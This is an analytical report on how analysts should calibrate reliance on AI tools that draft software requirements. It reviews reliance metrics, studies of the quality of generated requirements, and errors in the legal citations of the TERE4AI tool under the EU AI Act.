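Suppose an analyst, reviewer C, answers a series of questions about the triage system, such as how fast an alert must arrive, before seeing the tool's answers. They disagree on 40 questions. The tool is right on 30 of these and C on 10. She switches to the tool's answer on 24 of the 30, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. She keeps her own answer on 4 of the 10, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. In total, she gets 28 of the 40 right, more than the 10 she would have got right alone but fewer than the 30 she would have got right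 by always following the tool.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. C does not meet this standard. The standard is demanding, and a sensible reviewer could also fail it when the tool is nearly always right.

The researchers tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance (how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice) was about 30 per cent, and relative self-reliance (how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice) was about 72 per cent. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But a simple reluctance to change their minds could also explain the results, because participants switched to wrong advice about 28 per cent of the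 time, nearly as often as they switched to right advice. The task was hard, and participants in this group were right only 55.5 per cent of the time on their own.

So the two measures need to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but were associated with lower relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more also had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, though both effects were small. These participants tended to follow the AI's advice more whether it was right or wrong, which is another reason trust scores are a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate.

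### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

Reviewer C seems to rely on the tool both too little and too much. The first criticism is that she would have scored higher by always following it. The second is that she accepted 6 of its 10 wrong answers and rejected only 6 of its 30 right ones. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published experiments and attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

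Their alternative starts with the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ the person's own)

The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and draws the best conclusions from it. For C, suppose the meeting notes support the tool's answer on 30 of the 40 disputed questions, and the tool is right on 28 of those 30. On the other 10, the tool is right on two and C on eight. An ideal decision-maker who knew these rates would follow the tool on the 30 and C on the 10, and get 28 + 8 = 36 right. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent.

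C also followed the tool 30 times, 24 when it was right and 6 when it was wrong. Her reliance level is exactly appropriate, but she followed the tool on some of the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call the points lost this way discrimination loss. They measure it by comparing a person's score with the best score possible at the same reliance level. For C, that best score is 36, so her 8 missing points are all discrimination loss.

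Reviewer D has the opposite problem. He follows the tool on only 15 questions, all supported by the notes, and answers the rest himself. If those 15 are typical of the 30 supported questions, he gets 14 of them right. On his own, he gets 1 of the other 15 supported questions and 8 of the 10 unsupported ones right, for a total of 23. Nobody with the same information could do better on average while following the tool only 15 times. His 13-point shortfall from 36 is therefore all reliance loss, the loss from following the tool too rarely or too often.

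To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining the person and the AI. This gain is the ideal score minus the score from always following whichever of the two is better, here 36 − 30 = 6. They measure losses in the payoffs that the task assigns to right and wrong decisions, so an error that doesn't lower the payoff adds nothing to the loss, however far the reliance level is from the ideal.

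The two losses need different remedies. D would do better if someone told him how accurate the tool usually is. That wouldn't help C, whose trust lacks resolution. C needs a way to tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis used a generous benchmark, which treats the outcome of each recorded case as predictable and so makes discrimination loss look large, but Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a stricter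 one. If analysts reviewing requirements behave the same way, correcting their average level of trust would prevent few errors.

### Where the measures fit requirements badly

Most of this work assumes that people have their own answer before they see the AI's, but an analyst reviewing generated requirements usually doesn't. If the tool specifies 60 seconds for an alert, that is usually the first figure she has seen for it. Researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or the reliance level without an initial answer from her. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 had people decide and then revise, and 20 used novices, so the evidence comes mainly from conditions unlike an analyst's.

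Researchers could ask analysts to write requirements before seeing the AI's draft, but this would remove much of the point of a tool that drafts them and might change how analysts review. Schemmer and colleagues warn that answering first may reduce overreliance and may also anchor people to their own answers. They suggest using the answers of people who worked without AI to predict what a person would have answered. For requirements, a separate group of analysts could work from the same notes without AI. Their drafts would show what analysts tend to miss, but not what a particular analyst would have written.

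Reviewers can also edit requirements. An analyst who changes 60 seconds to 30 has neither followed the tool nor rejected its output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that modelling reliance as a choice between two recommendations doesn't suit cases where a person settles on something else, and the measures of Schemmer and colleagues cover only classification. The simple table of sound and defective requirements handles edits slightly better, since a researcher can score an edited requirement by whether the final version is sound. But that score combines the reviewer's skill at spotting defects with her skill at repairing them.

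Omissions are a more serious problem. Every measure so far is based on reviewers' decisions about requirements the tool produced, so none of them captures the requirements it left out. Suppose the nurses needed the 80 sound requirements and 10 more that the tool omitted. A reviewer who accepts all 80 and rejects all 20 defective ones scores zero for both overreliance and underreliance, but her specification covers only 80 of the 90 needs.

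Researchers could test how well reviewers spot omissions by removing some known requirements before the review and counting how many the reviewers restore. This works for needs that appear in the notes, but it can't measure how often reviewers miss a need that nobody mentioned, because nobody has a full list of those needs. The checking rule still applies in principle, with *p* as the chance that something important is missing and *c* as the time needed to reread the notes or return to the ward.

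The measures also assume that whether a requirement is sound or defective doesn't depend on who judges it. In the hotel experiment, the correct answers were known because crowd workers had written the fake reviews to order. Stakeholders in a hospital may disagree. Suppose the figures for reviewer B reflect the nurses' view, and the physicians consider 10 of the 80 "sound" requirements defective because they would set off too many alarms. If B accepted 8 of those 10, she accepted 10 of 30 defective requirements by the physicians' standard. The same decisions therefore give her an overreliance of 10 per cent by the nurses' standard and 33 per cent by the physicians'.

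Researchers studying personal and moral advice face a similar difficulty. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that the questions involved may have no single objectively correct answer, and that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning. A nurse who likes the 60-second limit may not ask where it came from. When a requirement is contested, the best response is often to take the question back to the people who disagree. A scoring scheme that counts only acceptance and rejection gives a reviewer no credit for this.

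### When the tool and the reviewer share evidence

A tool's advice is worth less to somebody who already has the evidence behind it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects the weight people should give an AI. In the model, a worker answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of separate cues, each informative but noisy. The worker and the AI each see some of the cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker also sees.

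Each side adds up its cues into a single number, which is positive if they favour yes and negative if they favour no. (It is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the cues are if the answer is yes.) Call the worker's number *h* and the AI's number *a*. A worker who ignores the overlap completely, which economists call correlation neglect, decides by the sign of

*h* + β*a*

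where β is what Kong and colleagues call trust. At β = 1 she gives the AI's evidence full weight, as if all of it were new to her. The shared cues then count twice.

This double counting can make her less accurate than she would be alone. At full trust, this happens when the overlap λ is above one half and the AI's capability (how informative its evidence is) is less than 2λ − 1 times her own. Giving the AI less weight reduces the loss of accuracy. Kong and colleagues therefore find that the trust level that maximises accuracy depends on capability and overlap, and is not always 1.

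The best β for such a worker follows from the weights that they derive for a perfectly rational one, because only the ratio of the two weights affects a yes-or-no decision. Writing H for the worker's capability and A for the AI's,

best β = H(1 − λ) ÷ (H − λA).

In the model with H = 1 and A = 0.7, the worker alone is right 76.0 per cent of the time and the AI alone 72.3 per cent. If they share no evidence, the best β is 1 and together they are right 82.2 per cent of the time. If the worker already has 90 per cent of the AI's cues, the best β is 0.27 and together they reach only 76.2 per cent. Full trust would then give 75.8 per cent, slightly below the worker alone. The AI is equally reliable in both cases, but the best weight on its advice is about a quarter as large in the second. Too much trust does little harm in this example, and most of the drop from 82.2 to 75.8 per cent occurs because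 the AI adds little new evidence.

Kong and colleagues then estimated the model's quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they analysed, AI help raised accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. They estimated β at 0.285, meaning that workers gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the rational weight. A simulated rule that gave this information its full rational weight was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the workers with GPT-4o but 1.4 points less accurate with Llama, perhaps because the workers could read Llama's reasoning, which was not available to the rule.

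The estimate of a quarter needs some caution. Kong and colleagues represented the AI's evidence on a question by how often the model answered it correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw a response but not this success rate, so they couldn't easily tell a question that the model always gets right from one that it gets right half the time. Part of the low weight may therefore reflect missing information rather than a lack of trust. The data are also a weak test of double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. They show that workers didn't ignore the overlap completely, but not how aware of it they were. The claim that the best level of trust depends on overlap comes from the mathematics, and the experiment illustrates it only weakly.

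The model is still a problem for anyone who uses the match between trust and reliability to decide how much weight to give a tool, even if low trust only compensates for a worker's failure to understand the overlap. A perfectly rational worker needs no such correction, so her best β is 1, but she still gives overlapping evidence less weight. She makes this adjustment when she combines the evidence, so it doesn't appear in β. Even if her belief about how often the AI is right matches its reliability exactly, she must also account for the overlap to decide how much its advice should change her view.

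Kong and colleagues also use "trust" to mean a weight in a decision, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. They chose this meaning deliberately because, in their model, a worker who takes the AI's stated probabilities at face value gives them the same weight whatever she believes about its overall capability. Calibrated trust can therefore still be defined as an accurate belief about a tool. How much weight a user gives the tool based on that belief depends on what she already knows, just as her decision to check its output depends on how serious a mistake would be.

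Overlap between the analyst and the tool may be much higher in requirements work than in ChatBench, because both often work from the same notes. If the notes say "within 60 seconds" because someone misheard a nurse, the tool will draft that limit and the analyst will confirm it against the notes, so their agreement is not evidence that the limit is correct. A nurse who has never seen the notes could be more likely to catch the error, even if she is worse than the analyst at judging requirements in general.

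## How reliable generated requirements are

Analysts can calibrate their trust in a tool only if they have some idea of how often it is right. No single accuracy figure exists for generated requirements. Researchers have compared drafts with experts' documents, program code, users' comments and the wishes of the people who wanted the software, and a requirement can pass one comparison and fail another.

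### What a reader can judge from the text

In *Challenges in applying large language models to requirements engineering tasks*, Norheim et al. write that the most commonly cited problems with requirements concern correctness, consistency and completeness. Correctness and completeness are also the hardest to score, because a judge has to look outside the document. This would be true of the invented triage requirement (notify the duty physician within 60 seconds when oxygen saturation falls below 90 per cent).

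| Criterion | Question about the triage requirement | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Would two readers agree on the trigger and the recipient? | The sentence |
| Verifiability | Could a tester measure whether the system complies? | The sentence |
| Consistency | Does another requirement set a different deadline? | The whole specification |
| Correctness | Is 90 per cent the right threshold for these patients? | Clinicians and patient data |
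| Necessity | Does anyone need this alert? | Nurses and physicians |
| Completeness | What else does the ward need, such as a way to silence false alarms? | Stakeholders and the ward itself |

Researchers usually have the sentence and the specification but no access to the ward, so they rarely have a ground truth (a reference known to be correct) for the last three criteria. Asking stakeholders doesn't always settle the matter, because they can disagree or change their minds once they see a prototype.

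### Form and wording

Generated requirements do well on criteria that a reader can check from the text alone. The master's thesis *An Industrial Case Study of Human and AI-generated System Requirements* (Rahmanpour, 2024) took a random sample of 30 from the 214 requirements that engineers had written for a maker of automotive valves. GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, wrote another 30 from a description of the product. Ten graduate students and ten engineers each rated five requirements of each kind without knowing which were which. They scored each requirement from −2 to +2 on each of four criteria: whether it clearly refers to a component or system, states a function, includes a target value and is verifiable.

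The engineers scored the generated requirements higher for referring to a component (1.62 against 1.08). No other difference, for engineers or students, was statistically significant. Rahmanpour infers from the similar ratings that experts could not readily tell the two kinds apart, but the survey did not test this by having them guess which was which.

The triage requirement would probably score close to +2 on all four statements. The meeting notes support only "The system shall alert staff quickly", which would lose marks because it has no target value and is hard to verify. A model can therefore score higher on this kind of scale by inventing a number than by reporting that nobody supplied one.

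Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, also found that generated requirements were strong in form. Their study took place at Fincons Group, an IT consulting company. Between June and September 2024 they gave three models, all since replaced, the presentations and meeting minutes that the company's analysts had used to specify one feature of a media rights management system. Each model summarised the documents and then wrote user stories 30 times, and the researchers kept the stories that recurred most. An automatic checker looked for format defects, such as several wishes joined by "and". Two of the researchers then judged whether each story named a concrete feature, gave a clear reason, described a problem rather than a solution, avoided ambiguity and didn't contradict itself. They rejected any story that failed on any of these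 points.

| Author | Stories | With a format defect | Rejected by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company analysts | 19 | 7 (37%) | 3 (16%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13 | 7 (54%) | 3 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 | 1 (7%) | 4 (29%) |

Requirements from GPT-4o and Llama had fewer format defects than the analysts' requirements, but were no better when people read them for meaning. The rejection rates are too close to rank the models and analysts on samples this small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42 per cent for GPT-4o and from about 6 to 38 per cent for the analysts. Even the researchers' criteria did not cover whether anyone wanted the feature.

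A more recent model still had trouble with wording. Korn and colleagues generated requirements from code with GPT-5.4-mini and checked them for "requirements smells", patterns of wording that often accompany quality problems. Of the 155 requirements that the model was supposed to write without smells, 38 (24.5 per cent) had at least one. The most common smell was packing several behaviours into one requirement. For example, one requirement for a messaging program combined marking a missing download as deleted with opening a different folder instead. A smell is not a confirmed defect, since a long requirement may do no harm if the programmer understands it.

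The judges in that study, doctoral students with experience in requirements engineering, often disagreed about the smells. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.213, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers had to write conventions and settle the disputes before they could report a rate. So wording may have no firm ground truth either, which is also a problem when language models are used to judge requirement quality, as Shefa and colleagues do in their benchmark.

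### Expert-like text with serious faults

A draft can closely resemble an expert's work and still be a poor basis for design. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) split a systems engineering document by human experts into parts and prompted various general-purpose language models to write corresponding segments. With careful prompting, the models produced text that language-processing algorithms could not distinguish from the experts'. The researchers then compared the texts closely and found three serious failure modes that they thought readers could easily miss. The triage project can illustrate all three.

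"Premature requirements definition" means committing to a requirement before people understand the problem well enough. People at the hospital's meeting asked for faster alerts, but they may not have settled why staff respond slowly. If staff are slow because the ward already has too many alarms, a requirement for another alarm makes things worse, even if it is well written.

The 60-second and 90 per cent figures are "unsubstantiated numerical estimates". An engineer who finds such figures in a specification may reasonably assume they came from clinical data, and then design around them.

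The third failure mode is a "propensity to overspecify", which means fixing details that the need leaves open. For example, "staff" in the need became "duty physician" in the draft. Requiring the alert to arrive by text message would also overspecify, because it would fix the technology before anyone had compared the options.

These findings are a good reason to distrust similarity to an expert document as a measure of quality. If the model had written 600 seconds where an expert wrote 60, most similarity scores would barely change, because the two sentences would differ by only one character. But a close reading of segments from one document can show only that these failures occur, not how often. The work appeared in February 2025, so the models are now more than a year and a half old. Models also don't add numbers everywhere. In Rahmanpour's study, the engineers rated the generated requirements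 slightly lower on average for including a target value (−0.36 against −0.10), although chance could explain the difference.

### Faithfulness to the source

Researchers can judge a requirement more firmly when they ask only whether it follows from the material the model received. If that material is source code, they can look for the behaviour in the program. Korn and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write 114 requirements that it presented as already implemented, and human evaluators could not find 7 of them in the code (6.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 12 per cent). Six came from a student project and one from Mattermost, a well-maintained open-source program. The researchers suggest that clearer code may help the model, but seven cases are too few to establish this.

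The model did much worse when Korn and colleagues asked for requirements that the code did *not* implement. They report that evaluators found 73.8 per cent of these to be implemented after all, but their published counts imply 38 of 41, or 93 per cent. The 73.8 per cent figure is identical to the recall in their results, which measures something else. The model seems to have kept describing the existing program despite the instructions. This is helpful for documenting old software, but not for planning a new feature, which needs requirements that the code does not yet meet.

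Conversation is a less explicit source than code, and the one comparable result for it is worse. About 6 of the 22 user stories that Sivakumar and colleagues' tool extracted from interviews were false, with an interval of about 13 to 48 per cent for the share of false stories. The two studies also used different models, prompts and judges, so the difference in source may not explain the whole gap.

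Written comments from users fall between these two in formality. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) had five small open models turn a sample of 90 mobile app reviews into specifications, using five styles of prompt. One of the researchers scored the results from 1 to 5. Across the 25 combinations of model and prompt, the scores average about 3.8 for clarity, 3.7 for completeness and 3.2 for fidelity (the paper's own averages for completeness and fidelity differ slightly). The text was fluent, but some of the requirements had no basis in the reviews, and the fidelity score falls as the share of such requirements rises. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini, all old and small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, so these scores are a weak guide to how a current commercial tool would perform.

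The same paper tested other requirements tasks, and the results varied widely. The small models' best F1 score was 0.74 for sorting reviews into feature requests, bug reports and other comments, but only 0.55 for identifying which quality a review concerned, such as usability or security. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.)

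Dąbrowski and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tracing. The models had to find developers' chat messages about nine goals of the Rust programming language project or about the goals' tracking issues. Between 53 and 91 per cent of their top five suggestions were valid, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of link. GPT-5.5 was better at linking messages to issues, which describe concrete tasks, than to broad goals, while DeepSeek-R1 had its best result on goals. Neither model wrote any requirements, so these figures don't measure how reliable a drafting tool would be. The researchers also couldn't measure what share of the true links the models had found, because no full list of those links existed for the 80,642 messages.

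### What the drafts leave out

Omissions are harder to measure than false statements, and studies define "completeness" differently. Rahmanpour calls a single requirement complete if it has its four expected parts, while Dąbrowski and colleagues call a specification complete if it covers what the reviews contain. Neither definition measures whether the list covers everything the ward needs, which is what matters most to a hospital.

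Pasquale and colleagues compared the generated stories with those the company's analysts had written. Their published mapping links GPT-4o's 20 stories to 12 of the analysts' 19. All three models missed some of the same stories, which the researchers attribute to the analysts knowing things about the project that the documents did not record. A model that sees only the documents would have to guess any story that depends on that knowledge.

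The figure of 12 may also be too high. One analyst wrote a story requiring that a business user be able to run a basic search, and that the system decide whether to process it immediately or in the background. The researchers matched six of GPT-4o's stories to this one. The two they quote are about a content manager and a sales manager searching by different kinds of rights, and neither mentions how the system should process the search. A programmer working only from those two would not know that the system had to make this decision.

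An analyst who had written the original documents reviewed a sample of the output and made a similar complaint. The stories were coherent but listed features without specifying exactly what to build. The analyst estimated that the drafts would reduce the time needed by 10 to 15 per cent. Pasquale and colleagues point out that an analyst might underrate the tool to protect their own role. That is a fair point, but other readers can check the complaint about missing detail.

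An expert's own mistakes and omissions can also distort any comparison with their list. Suppose a tool drafts 100 requirements for the hospital and 70 of them match the analysts' list. A researcher would report that 70 per cent are right. But the nurses might want 10 of the other 30, which the analysts had overlooked, and might reject 5 of the 70 because the analysts and the tool relied on the same mistaken note. The true figure would then be 75 per cent, which nobody could discover from the two lists.

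### When the person with the need is the judge

The most direct way around this problem is to ask the people who wanted the software. For *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, Hymel and Johnson (2025) had 50 people each submit a written idea for a program. They gave each idea to GPT-4, with a single prompt asking for at least 40 user stories, and to a freelance specialist from the hiring site Upwork, who had one hour to list at least 20 features and could not ask questions. The person who submitted the idea then rated both documents from 1 to 10 on how well they matched it.

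The generated documents averaged 8.45 and the freelancers' 7.35, a statistically significant difference that Hymel and Johnson give as 1.12 points. They also report a trend towards greater completeness, of 10.2 per cent. That figure is the gap between the shares of documents rated "fairly complete". The completeness ratings as a whole did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.877), so it is hardly evidence that the generated documents were more complete.

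Participants tended to think that human experts had written the documents they found better aligned. Documents they believed a person had written averaged 8.52, and those they attributed to AI averaged 7.38. They were not good at telling the two apart, since about 60 per cent recognised the generated document but 58 per cent also attributed the freelancer's document to AI. Perhaps they liked a document and concluded that a person must have written it, or perhaps they suspected AI and marked the document down. Either way, someone who attributes good drafts to people and weak ones to AI will underestimate the tool, even after seeing it produce good work.

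The design favours the model in several ways. Much of a good analyst's value comes from asking questions, and the freelancers couldn't ask any. Hymel and Johnson acknowledge that the usual process takes weeks or months of discussion. The generated document was always "Document 01", so any tendency to rate the first document higher would have helped it, and it had about five more user stories on average. Both researchers also work for Crowdbotics, the software company that sponsored the research. The result is still reasonable evidence that GPT-4, with one prompt and about six cents' worth of computing, could produce a first list that people liked at least as well as an hour of a freelancer's unaided work.

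The scores are much weaker evidence about individual requirements, because each participant gave one score to a whole document. The head of the emergency department might rightly give 9 out of 10 to a list of 40 requirements that mostly suit her ward, yet miss an alarm threshold that no one had asked for.

### A map of the evidence

The studies cover different tasks and criteria, and few results bear on the same cell.

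| Task | Study and model | Best available result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting from a short written idea | Hymel and Johnson; GPT-4 | Mean rating of 8.45 out of 10, against 7.35 for freelancers | Fit with the stakeholder's idea, for a whole document |
| Drafting from slides and minutes | Pasquale and colleagues; GPT-4o | 2 of 20 stories with format defects; 12 of the analysts' 19 stories covered | Form; coverage |
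| Extracting from interviews | Sivakumar and colleagues; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 6 of 22 stories false | Faithfulness to speakers |
| Drafting from app reviews | Dąbrowski and colleagues; five small open models | About 3.2 out of 5 | Faithfulness to reviews |
| Drafting from source code | Korn and colleagues; GPT-5.4-mini | 7 of 114 not in the code; 38 of 155 with smells | Faithfulness to code; wording |
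| Drafting technical requirements for valves | Rahmanpour; GPT-4 | Ratings similar to or better than those of engineers' requirements | Form |
| Drafting parts of systems engineering documents | Topcu and colleagues; various models | Three serious failure modes, without rates | Substance |
| Drafting from legislation | Siqueira de Cerqueira; evaluation still planned | None yet | None yet |

The case for the tools is strongest on form. Faithfulness varies with the source, and in studies that report errors as counts, error rates range from about 6 per cent for code to about 27 per cent for interviews. Coverage is incomplete wherever the source documents are incomplete. For correctness and necessity, a reviewer most needs to know what share of individual requirements stakeholders would reject if asked about each one, and none of these studies reports that figure.

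The analyst can still make some decisions using the available rates. In the earlier example, a half-hour review catches 60 per cent of defects. If 6 per cent of requirements are defective, a review is worthwhile when a defect would lose the project more than about 14 hours. If 27 per cent are defective, the figure is about 3 hours. On either estimate, she should check the alarm threshold, where a defect would lose 400 hours, and can accept the screen label, where it would lose 2. For losses between 3 and 14 hours, her decision depends on which study her project resembles. Neither rate includes requirements that match the source but don't meet anyone's needs. Counting them as defects could raise the rate and make more checks worthwhile.

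All the models in the table are older than the newest flagship models of late 2026, for which this report has no published results on writing requirements. The newer models probably misread transcripts less often than GPT-4o or the small open models did, and it would be a mistake to dismiss current tools because of Llama 2's scores. Better models are less likely to fix omissions caused by missing information. If nobody tells the model that the ward treats many patients with chronic lung disease, it can at best ask about them or guess. These studies tested how well models draft from fixed material, not how well they ask questions. Korn and colleagues also did not include safety-critical or heavily regulated software, where errors do the most harm.

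A hospital could fill part of the gap itself. An analyst might pick 50 of the tool's requirements at random and review each with the nurses and physicians who will use the system. If they found 5 defective, the estimated defect rate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 21 per cent. This estimate is still imprecise, but it concerns the right tool, ward and criterion. It would no longer apply once the vendor changed the model, and it would not cover missing requirements unless the analyst also asked the nurses what they had expected to find.

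## Grounding, citations and automated checks

If a hospital's tool gets 10 of every 100 requirements wrong, the hospital can look for a more reliable tool or help its analysts find the 10. A signal is anything that helps an analyst tell good output from bad, such as a citation or a warning label. Calibrated trust needs signals as well as reliability, because analysts can't work out which requirements to check from a lower error rate alone.

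Developers tend to call both kinds of measure "trustworthiness-enhancing strategies". TERE4AI, the tool that drafts requirements from the European Union's AI Act, is a good example for telling them apart, because its developers list six strategies and have published sample output that anyone can compare with the Act.

### How TERE4AI works

*TERE4AI* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues) reports that an earlier version of the tool used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Some of the resulting legal citations were inaccurate. The developers attributed this to the length of the AI Act and to the search method, which does not preserve how the Act's provisions fit together. The Act runs to 144 pages, with 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain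 a law's purpose.

They replaced it with a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the relationships between them. Each article, paragraph and recital is an item, and links record which paragraph belongs to which article. The developers first tried extracting this structure with a language model, but it took over 20 minutes per run and cut some provisions short. They then wrote ordinary pattern-matching code, which finishes in seconds and gives the same result every time.

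A language model built the other half of the graph, which links the Act to seven non-binding ethical principles for AI published by an expert group advising the European Commission. For each of the Act's 519 paragraphs, the model chose the relevant principles, scored the relevance of each from 0 to 1 and wrote a reason. This produced 590 alignments, or just over one per paragraph. No legal or ethics expert has formally validated them, and the developers acknowledge that some may be spurious and others missing.

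When a user describes an AI system, four agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 work on the description in order:

1. The elicitation agent extracts the system's domain, purpose and data, and sets ten risk flags. It prefers false alarms to misses.
2. The analysis agent assigns a risk category. A prohibited practice ends the process. A use listed in Annex III makes the system high-risk, and other systems fall into two lower categories.
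3. The specification agent drafts the requirements. For a high-risk system, it works from Articles 8 to 27 and gives each requirement a citation, quoted legal text, an ethical principle and criteria for verifying it.
4. The validation agent checks which articles and principles the requirements cover, and looks for contradictions and redundancies.

In a chain like this, an early mistake affects everything after it. If each of the four agents were right 95 per cent of the time and could not fix an earlier agent's mistake, all four would be right only 81 per cent of the time. An error in the risk category could be especially serious, because a high-risk system that the tool classified as minimal-risk would not get the requirements it needs.

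*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this step from a different system. It contains 339 scenarios in four risk categories, and a retrieval-based system reached F1 scores of 0.87 for the prohibited category and 0.85 for the high-risk one. But a language model wrote the scenarios and was instructed to make each fit its category, so they are probably more clear-cut than a hospital's own description of its software.

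### Which strategies do which job

One way to classify a strategy is to imagine hiding it from the user. If the requirements would stay the same, the strategy is only a signal.

| Strategy | What it does in TERE4AI | Could it improve the output? | Could it help a user judge the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent collaboration | Divides the work among four agents | Yes | No |
| Structured communication | Makes agents exchange data in a fixed format | Yes, by preventing malformed data | No |
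| Knowledge graph grounding | Gives agents the relevant legal text | Yes | Only if the user sees the text |
| LLM-as-judge | Has a model assess the requirements | Only if somebody acts on its findings | Yes, if its verdicts are accurate |
| Coverage metrics | Give the share of articles and principles covered | No | Yes, by revealing gaps |
| Source traceability | Attaches citations and quoted text | No | Yes, if the user follows them |

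The developers describe the agents as running in sequence and mention no step that sends a faulty requirement back for rewriting. The judge may therefore be useful mainly for flagging faulty requirements.

The interface also labels each requirement's confidence as high, medium or low. The developers haven't reported how often "high" requirements turn out to be right, so reviewers can't yet tell whether to rely on the labels. The interface also shows a relevance score, which measures how closely each requirement relates to an ethical principle. Users could easily mistake a score of 0.9 for a 90 per cent chance that the requirement is correct.

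The research behind the strategies also mixes the two jobs. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) began *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* with 2,006 publications from 2019 to early 2025 on trust or ethics in language models and generative AI. They used software to analyse the whole set, and read the 68 papers whose abstracts contained a word beginning with "trust". The 18 definitions and 20 strategies they found come only from these 68, not from the full set. The most cited strategies were fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), retrieval-augmented generation and knowledge graphs. All three mainly change what a model produces.

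The 18 definitions cover both trust and trustworthiness. One concerns whether a model is robust enough to use in adversarial conditions, which is a property of the tool. Another concerns a person's belief that an AI agent will help them reach their goals, and comes with a warning about excessive trust in software engineering. A strategy that improves one may not improve the other. The researchers also found that developers are responsible for 16 of the 20 strategies, which leaves few for the people who must decide whether to believe the output.

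The two TERE4AI papers differ on where the six strategies came from. Siqueira de Cerqueira writes in the doctoral paper that the bibliometric study identified all six. According to the paper on the tool, the developers added LLM-as-judge and the coverage metrics later, after learning from earlier versions. These two are among the three strategies that could most directly help a user judge the output.

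### Checking the published citations

At least three of the five specific legal references in the tool paper's examples are wrong. The five references are two uses of Annex III, one prohibition and two sample requirements.

One sample requirement, for a hospital's emergency triage system, calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias in data sets, citing Article 10(5)(f–g). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, places the duties on bias in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). Article 10(5) set strict conditions on when a provider could process sensitive personal data to look for bias, so an analyst who followed the citation would not have found those duties.

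The amendment then deleted Article 10(5) and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. The developers published before this change, but their citation of Article 10(5) was already wrong.

The example of a prohibited system is one that generates intimate images of people without their consent. The developers report that the tool correctly found it illegal under Article 5(1)(c), which they describe as a ban on manipulative techniques and on such images. But the explicit ban on these images came only with the July amendment, as Article 5(1)(ba). It takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Point (c) probably doesn't cover manipulation either, since Davvetas and colleagues list manipulation first and social scoring third among the original bans.

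The tool also generated the claim that nobody could legally develop such a system in the EU. That claim is too broad even under the new ban, which covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. According to the EU's explanatory text, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability.

The remaining error involves Annex III. The developers cite point 5(a) as the reason why both a system for promotion and dismissal decisions and a hospital triage system are high-risk, describing the point as "AI in healthcare" in the triage example. The descriptions are incompatible, so at least one must be wrong. The employment example is more likely to be wrong, because *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which tests AI systems on 110 questions about the Act, places a platform for triaging emergency calls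 under point 5. The triage example could still cite the wrong letter within point 5.

Both systems may well be high-risk whichever point of Annex III applies, but the point can still affect what a hospital must do. For instance, Virgolin and colleagues note that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment does not apply to uses under point 2, so a hospital with the wrong reference might prepare an unnecessary assessment or omit a required one.

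Three errors in five references are weak evidence of the tool's overall error rate, because the developers chose the examples, one triage description alone produced 57 requirements, and a person may have introduced some of the mistakes while writing the paper. But the errors appear in examples meant to demonstrate legal grounding, and the validation agent's tasks include checking whether citations are valid. Storing an accurate copy of the law therefore does not guarantee that readers get the right reference.

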